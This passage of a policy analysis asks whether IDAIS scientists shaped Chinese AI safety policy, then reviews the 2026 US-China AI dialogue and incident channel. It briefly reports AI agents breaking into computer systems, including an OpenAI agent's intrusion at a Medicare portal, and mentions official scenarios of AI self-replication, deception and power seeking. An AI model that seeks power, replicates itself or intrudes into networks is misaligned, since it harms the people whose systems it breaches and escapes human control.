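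The resemblance is weaker in the Chinese version, which keeps the red lines but drops the thresholds and contains only a call for early warning about such systems. The document also gives the United Nations the central role and includes a promise of help for developing countries, as Chinese diplomatic texts usually do. Signatories were among the people behind CnAISDA, so the shared wording mostly shows that they repeated themselves. The same wording from a ministry would be much better evidence of influence on policy.

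China would probably have set up a body like CnAISDA without the scientists, since ten jurisdictions had one by the time of the Paris summit and China dislikes being left out of new international groups. But it might have had a different focus. When France and India announced theirs that January, neither discussed whether people might struggle to control advanced AI, while CnAISDA's founders made catastrophic risks one of its main concerns. The most likely reason is the people in charge. It is less clear how much IDAIS influenced them, because they had also attended the Bletchley summit or worked on the International AI Safety Report, and some had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023, before the dialogues existed.

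### What the Carnegie study found

The most thorough investigation so far is the June 2025 Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. They concluded that the group behind CnAISDA "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership", and pointed to Xi's April 2025 remarks on warning and emergency response. But they saw the government's backing for CnAISDA mainly as a bid for a global role, and left open whether the group could use its standing abroad to influence policy at home.

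Scott Singer went further in his contribution to the DigiChina forum, writing that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" was "directly borrowed" from international texts such as the Venice statement. If so, this would be a rare case of Xi using an IDAIS phrase.

The claim is weak. The Venice signatories called AI safety a global public good, while Xi said that AI itself can be one. Loke reads this as a promise to share technology and know-how with developing countries. Another contributor, Kevin Neville, translates the phrase as "international public good" and sees it as part of China's wider diplomacy. A government can share AI as a public good without addressing its dangers. The idea that AI safety is a public good could also have come from sources other than Venice. The Ditchley statement included it, and Xue was the lead drafter of a Chinese paper on the idea published in July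 2024, two months before Venice.

Besides Guest's work on the organisers' guide, Carnegie is tied to the dialogues through its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed the Venice statement. This is a reason to check the study's hopeful passages carefully, but its main finding about the government's motives is not flattering to the scientists.

The study proposed judging CnAISDA's influence by how seriously China's leaders would treat frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. The result was mixed. CnAISDA ran the first plenary session on safety in the conference's history, where Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT and not a signatory, warned that people could misuse AI in connection with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The conference also produced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, but Concordia AI found that the premier's speech was very similar to the previous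 year's.

### Emergency preparedness

Chinese officials raised the basic idea of emergency preparedness before the scientists did. In July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun compared AI to a "runaway wild horse" and asked for risk warning and response mechanisms. MIRI dates China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for a rapid response, to 20 October 2023, 11 days before the Ditchley statement came out.

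The policy also had earlier sources within China. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the DigiChina forum, found that Xi's exact phrase about monitoring, warning and emergency response was new in April 2025, but that similar mechanisms already appeared in the 2021 national ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan, which the government had revised two months before he spoke. They concluded that Xi was amplifying existing priorities, not changing direction. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement that July, so the organisation had no obvious reason to play down the scientists' influence.

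Xue chaired the committee that published the 2021 guidelines, so a future signatory helped write official language on human control two years before the first dialogue. His role is good evidence that a scholar can shape a Chinese policy text, but it offers little support for the claim that IDAIS statements do, because in this case the official text came first.

The Venice signatories added proposals for a joint contingency plan, tripwires and an international body to coordinate national authorities. Officials had not already called for these details, so the timing is consistent with the scientists having influenced policy. The evidence that they had access to policymakers is weak. After the Venice meeting in September 2024, the next known session with senior Chinese officials was in July 2025, three months after Xi had spoken. Signatories could have briefed officials privately in between,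 or through CnAISDA, but there is no public record of this.

The wording of Chinese policy also shows little sign of the statements' influence. Xi did not mention tripwires or a plan written jointly with other countries, even when he spoke to foreign governments in July 2026. China has planned for disasters for decades and could have added AI to its plans without the Venice statement.

Another reason to doubt the scientists' influence is that Chinese officials may picture an AI emergency quite differently. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible. A government that trusts in those powers still needs an emergency system, but it may see little use for a phone line to other governments.

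If the scientists affected emergency policy, the effect is most likely to be found in the conference's July 2025 action plan, which proposed a framework for sharing threat information between countries. No one has published the names of the plan's drafters. The Shanghai dialogue ended one day before the plan's release, too late to influence it, but the Venice dialogue was early enough to have done so. In the week of the release, two Tsinghua institutes, led by Fu Ying and Xue, co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Concordia AI, Carnegie and two Oxford groups. This suggests that signatories were still pursuing the idea and working out details that officials had not specified.

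### Red lines

In January 2024, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control over AI is a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Beijing statement, with its five red lines, came two months later, but the scientists had already asked for red lines at Ditchley in October 2023. Chinese officials hardly needed to borrow the phrase from them, though, because they had used "red line" for years for limits such as the minimum area of farmland.

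The dangers on the list are more distinctive than the phrase. TC260's first framework, which includes a scenario of AI copying itself and seeking power, came out six months after the scientists presented their red lines to officials. The briefing, the timing and the partial match in content make the framework the best candidate for an official text that the scientists influenced.

Even so, the two match only loosely. TC260's scenario included AI becoming self-aware, which the scientists had not mentioned. The committee also did not emphasize deception until the 2026 version, and by then examples were in the news, so it could have learned of them without reading the Shanghai statement. Self-replication and power seeking were likewise standard topics in the research literature well before 2024.

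Minutes of TC260's meetings or an early draft with comments could settle the question, but neither is public. On present evidence, the scientists may have helped get these dangers onto an official list, though they did not secure a ban on any of them.

### Developer assurances

Chinese officials have not adopted safety cases, so there is no policy on them that the scientists could have influenced. The closest steps are the party's 2024 call for an AI safety supervision system and the industry pledge of December 2024.

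The party's call came four months after the Beijing meeting, where the scientists had asked for developers to prove their systems safe. But Singer and colleagues report that the official explanation of the decision mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official from Jiangsu province then wrote in the *People's Daily* that China should research "frontier safety technology", which is closer to the scientists' concerns, but one provincial official's article does not establish what the party's leaders meant.

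The industry pledge seems to owe more to the commitments that developers made in Seoul in May 2024 than to the Venice statement. Singer and colleagues describe it as China's domestic version of those commitments. If anything, the pledge may have influenced the dialogue, since the two CAICT staff signed the Shanghai statement in July 2025, seven months after the pledge came out. CAICT had probably finished revising the pledge weeks before that dialogue, so the meeting is unlikely to have affected the revision.

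Zhipu may be an exception among the companies. It joined the Seoul commitments two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and the dialogue could have encouraged it to do so. But ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, and ByteDance did not join the commitments.

### Why the sceptics expect little influence

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an essay for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) argues that the American debate is about safety and speed, while the tension in China is between speed and control, above all the party's control over information and social order. In Lee's account, the Ministry of State Security and the internet regulator prioritize control, while the economic planners and the industry ministry prioritize speed, with a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart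 devices by 2030. The people who worry about frontier risks appear to have "far less institutional authority" than these agencies.

In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, set out six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. Chinese companies have adopted the same priorities. According to Lee, they worry more about breaking rules on political content than about a future capability threshold.

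Lee's account explains most of the binding rules well. It is less good at explaining why TC260 writes about AI seeking power, which is not a censorship concern. Lee concedes that such concerns exist in Chinese policy and that the essay's division of the bureaucracy is imperfect, because the internet regulator, which it places on the side of control, also supervises TC260.

Others doubt that China's leaders share the scientists' basic view of AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, told Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI* that people in the safety field have long tended to conclude that artificial general intelligence is close, but that China's political leaders have not. They see AI as a tool for improving many industries and judge each new piece of evidence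 separately. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) had found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still tied to technological progress and rivalry with other countries.

That may be changing. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said Xi's July 2026 speech was the first known time he had warned specifically of losing control over AI, though she was not convinced that he meant the same thing as the international safety community (DigiChina). On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The article did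 not call for slowing down. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

Signatories have been saying much the same since 2023 and may have had some influence, but two other things changed in 2026. AI agents broke into real computer systems in a run of incidents, and Chinese models got much closer to the frontier. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argues that the second change matters a good deal. While Chinese models lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are catching up, a government that wants to lead has to engage with what worries other countries. Lu cites the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an expression of those worries. On this view, the scientists' appeals matter as a sign of what foreign audiences expect, even if they persuaded nobody in Beijing.

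### Does the state influence the signatories?

The government could also have influenced the scientists. It gains from having respected scientists at international meetings, and it can encourage the ones whose message suits it. The Chinese translation of the Venice text uses the government's term for an emergency plan, and CnAISDA's launch document is full of official themes.

Some of the signatories' requests are awkward for the Chinese government, so they can't simply be repeating its line. They wanted to restrict market access as a penalty, and in London they asked for laws delaying the release of open models. A reasonable guess is that each side has borrowed from the other. Scientists choose words that officials can accept, and officials then find those words convenient. After a few such exchanges, it is hard to tell which side a phrase came from.

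Looking foreign can also hurt a proposal in China. In September 2026 the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", Lee reports. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, recalls a similar reaction to climate change. For years Chinese negotiators resisted binding emissions cuts, and some commentators called climate change a Western plot to hold China back. Chan dates the turning point to a study that 12 Chinese government agencies worked on for four years and published in 2006. It found that climate change was already threatening China's food supply.

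If AI follows that pattern, a joint statement with Western colleagues will persuade fewer officials than a Chinese assessment of risks to China. The signatories and their institutions could still help write such an assessment. Shanghai AI Laboratory made a small start by testing 18 models, but nothing on the scale of the climate study exists for AI.

### What historians know about Soviet scientists

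The Beijing signatories drew a comparison with the Cold War, when, they wrote, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". Historians have much better evidence for that claim than anyone has that IDAIS influenced Chinese policy.

The best-studied case is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles. The argument for the treaty was that if one side builds a shield, the other will build more missiles to get through it, leaving both less safe. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how a small community of American strategists and scientists developed such ideas around 1960, took them into the Kennedy administration, and spread them to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and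 Murray Gell-Mann made the case against missile defence, and the Soviet participants disagreed. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument in 1967 when American leaders put it to him in person, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

Matthew Evangelista, also a political scientist, traced the Soviet side in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), using archives, memoirs and interviews. His evidence includes a letter that the physicist Andrei Sakharov sent to the party leadership in July 1967, urging it to accept the American offer to limit missile defences. The argument clearly came first, Soviet scientists adopted it in a recognisable form, and the letter shows that one of them put it to the leadership. Whether this made a difference is still open to argument, because Moscow had other reasons to sign. The Soviet missile defence system worked poorly and cost a lot, and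 the Americans were about to build their own.

Evangelista makes a similar case about nuclear testing. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev and worked with American scientists. In 1986 those scientists set up instruments near the main Soviet test site to show that outsiders could verify a test ban. Evangelista argues that such scientists helped persuade Gorbachev to prolong a halt in Soviet tests.

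He also observed that in a centralised state, outsiders' ideas have trouble reaching the top, but few people can block an idea once the leader accepts it. This may apply to China. If it does, one trusted adviser matters more than 30 signatures, and the main question about IDAIS is whether any signatory has the kind of access to Xi that Velikhov had to Gorbachev. Xi has praised Yao in a public letter, but that is far less access than an adviser on AI would have.

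Historians could study Sakharov's letter properly only after the Soviet Union began to open its archives, more than 20 years after he wrote it. No comparable letter from a Chinese signatory has become public, and if one exists, outsiders may have to wait as long to read it.

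## How much of this have China and the United States agreed in official talks?

China and the United States have made two written commitments on AI, both in September 2026. They will hold a dialogue about its risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each government described these commitments in three sentences, and neither seems to have said publicly what counts as an incident, which office would send a warning, or what the other country should do after receiving one. Compared with the Venice proposals, the agreement still lacks a shared plan for responding to an emergency.

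### The talks before September 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the talks produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement probably required neither side to give up much, but both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

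The two governments returned to the subject when President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the leaders agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. The following week, specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

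People on both sides explained the talks in terms of rivalry. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and weaknesses. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage in AI.

### What did the two governments write down?

Economic officials did much of the groundwork. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). They talked about sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Despite trust deficit, US and China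 explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments instead published separate lists of outcomes, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

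ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" a dialogue and would hold the next exchange by November. According to the Chinese list, they agreed to establish one and would hold the next exchange in November.

The two governments also used different names for the technology. The White House called it "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government still wrote "AI". The name hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful when American officials report that Xi agreed to something that China's own statements don't include.

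The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The published wording does not make clear whether the two countries would communicate about an accident with a military AI system through that arrangement or through the new AI channel.

### What did officials report in November?

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also described a direct channel for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. These were American expectations, and the Chinese list from September does not include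 exchanging testing practices.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

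The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go much further than the 2024 understanding, which covers only the use of nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is weaker, because the reports rest on Bessent's interview. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, also points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on.

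| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Strength of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | White House list, September | Official list, September | Both wrote it down |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House list, September | Official list, September | Both wrote it down |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, 10 November | Not in the September list | An American expectation |
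| Guardrails | Trump's remarks in November | A call to keep AI "always under human control" | Reported, without details |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent's interview, 20 November | No explanation of how it would work | Reported by one side |

### Have the dialogue and the channel started?

Chinese and U.S. officials have discussed AI at least once, in New York. Both governments wrote in September about the "next" exchange, so they apparently count the New York talks as the first.

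The public record is less clear about the November exchange. According to Newsroom America, Bessent said in his speech that the United States had begun the dialogue. But Shi and Liu (2026), who covered the same speech for Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, wrote that the two countries were still establishing it. A week later, the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation there may have been the promised exchange. Officials may also have met without announcing it.

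Less is known about the incident channel. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the countries were setting up, and there has been no clear sign since that it has opened.

### How does the channel compare with the Venice list?

The table compares the Venice requests with what the two governments had made public by mid-November.

| Venice request | What China and the United States have published |
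|---|---|
| Defined incidents | No definition. Bessent spoke of "serious incidents", and the Venice signatories did not define the term either |
| Duty to report | None. Bessent expects prompt warnings, but the September texts contain no obligation or deadline |
| Named authorities | None |
| Tripwires | None |
| Joint contingency plan | None |
| International body | None. The channel is only between the two countries |

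These gaps would matter if, for example, a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's network while doing routine research. American officials would see an intrusion from China and might suspect the Chinese military. Chinese officials could call quickly to explain that a commercial agent had gone wrong and help the hospital shut it out.

Before anyone in Beijing could make that call, the company would have to notice what its agent had done and tell the government. China's incident rules might not require the company to report damage to a network in another country. An official would then have to decide that the case was serious enough to report to the United States, and know which office to contact. A hotline could not have shortened the almost eight weeks OpenAI took to notice its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal.

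The Americans would also have to believe the caller. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for incidents and responses, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A country could also mistake a deliberate act for a technical failure, because a government caught spying could blame a rogue agent. Logs that outsiders can check, like those Dong Ting proposes, would help with both problems.

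The AI channel's usefulness also depends on whether both sides answer, and nothing published about it requires them to. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

Even so, a channel without rules can be a reasonable start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. A similar delay would be much riskier for AI, given how quickly models are improving at cyberattacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

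A finance ministry can negotiate a channel, but it does not normally test AI models or respond to cyberattacks. If the Treasury remains in charge on the American side, it will need support from a technical agency that can judge a warning within minutes.

### Who has been working on the missing details?

The closest unofficial work began in July 2025, before the governments agreed on a channel, when Fu Ying's and Xue Lan's institutes co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination. The two topics go together because a government has to recognise an AI emergency before it can coordinate a response with anyone else.

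The Shanghai workshop took place 14 months before the September agreement, but hotlines are a familiar idea, and there is no public record that the negotiators in New York used anything from the workshop.

Researchers at Fu Ying's centre have since described some gaps in the official channel. On 24 September, two days before the Chinese government published its list of outcomes, China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quoted two of them. Sun Chenghao wanted the governments to identify the responsible departments, clarify which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. Zhou Bo wanted clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. These conditions would be similar to tripwires, though the set response would be only a phone call.

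Sun and Zhou were therefore asking for several of the things the Venice signatories had wanted. That they could do so in a state newspaper suggests that Chinese officials do not consider the subject off limits. The two governments then published an agreement without any of these details, either because they could not settle them in time or because they preferred to stay vague. In October, experts at Brookings also discussed how the AI dialogue could work in practice, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

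### The argument over slowing down

The agreement came less than two weeks after a public dispute about the pace of AI development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they agreed with him, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

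On Monday, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In the remarks Xinhua published, Guo did not mention a slowdown or deny that AI was dangerous. By criticizing confrontation, Guo may have been objecting to Amodei's view of the world as much as to the proposal. Lim (2026) notes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Amodei's essay presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

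On the same Monday, the standards committee TC260 published the third version of its framework, which warns about loss of control and calls for emergency response. The Chinese government thus dismissed an American executive's alarm while one of its own committees described some of the same dangers. Sun took a similar position ten days later, listing AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as risks both countries share. In China Daily's report, neither he nor Zhou discussed slowing down.

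These positions can be reconciled because an emergency system leaves Chinese developers free to build what they like until something goes wrong, while a slowdown would restrict them all the time. A slowdown would also raise the question of who decides when it ends, and Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal role in setting international AI standards. Washington imposed new curbs on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)), so officials in Beijing could easily see a proposed slowdown as another way to hold China back.

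Self-interest does not fully explain China's reply, because Chinese developers would have a chance to catch up if only the leading American companies slowed down. The reply makes more sense if officials expected pressure on China to slow down too, or objected to China being portrayed as the threat.

The American government was not keen on new limits either. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The two governments were closer to each other on limits than either was to Amodei. An incident channel suits both governments because it doesn't require either to delay a model.

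In their joint statements, the IDAIS signatories have not asked for a general slowdown, but the red lines and safety cases they propose would slow some of the most advanced projects. A government unwilling to accept any delay would therefore have to reject some of their proposals.

None of the Chinese signatories seems to have publicly backed Amodei or criticised the ministry's reply. The closest any of them came to open disagreement was much earlier, when Zeng Yi signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their silence in September is weak evidence of their views, because an adviser to the State Council would gain nothing by contradicting the foreign ministry over an American executive's essay, and a Chinese scientist who wants more caution could still resent China being cast as the authoritarian side in a race.

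### Why does China prefer the United Nations?

Beijing prefers to work out general rules on AI at the United Nations rather than in a club of companies or rich countries. After the Geneva talks in 2024, its foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Two months later, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capabilities.

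The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance suits this approach. The General Assembly created the forum in August 2025 and scheduled its first session for July 2026 in Geneva. Every member state can take part, which gives weight to the many developing countries that China courts with training and open models. American companies have no special role in setting the terms. The Trump administration is much less enthusiastic about such bodies. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

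The Global Dialogue could help countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, but it is poorly suited to handling one because it is a forum for discussion, excludes military AI, and cannot require governments to report anything. China has therefore kept the two tasks separate, using the UN for principles and a direct line to Washington for emergencies. A country like Australia can speak at the UN but has no access to the direct line, even though an American or Chinese AI agent may well break into its computers.
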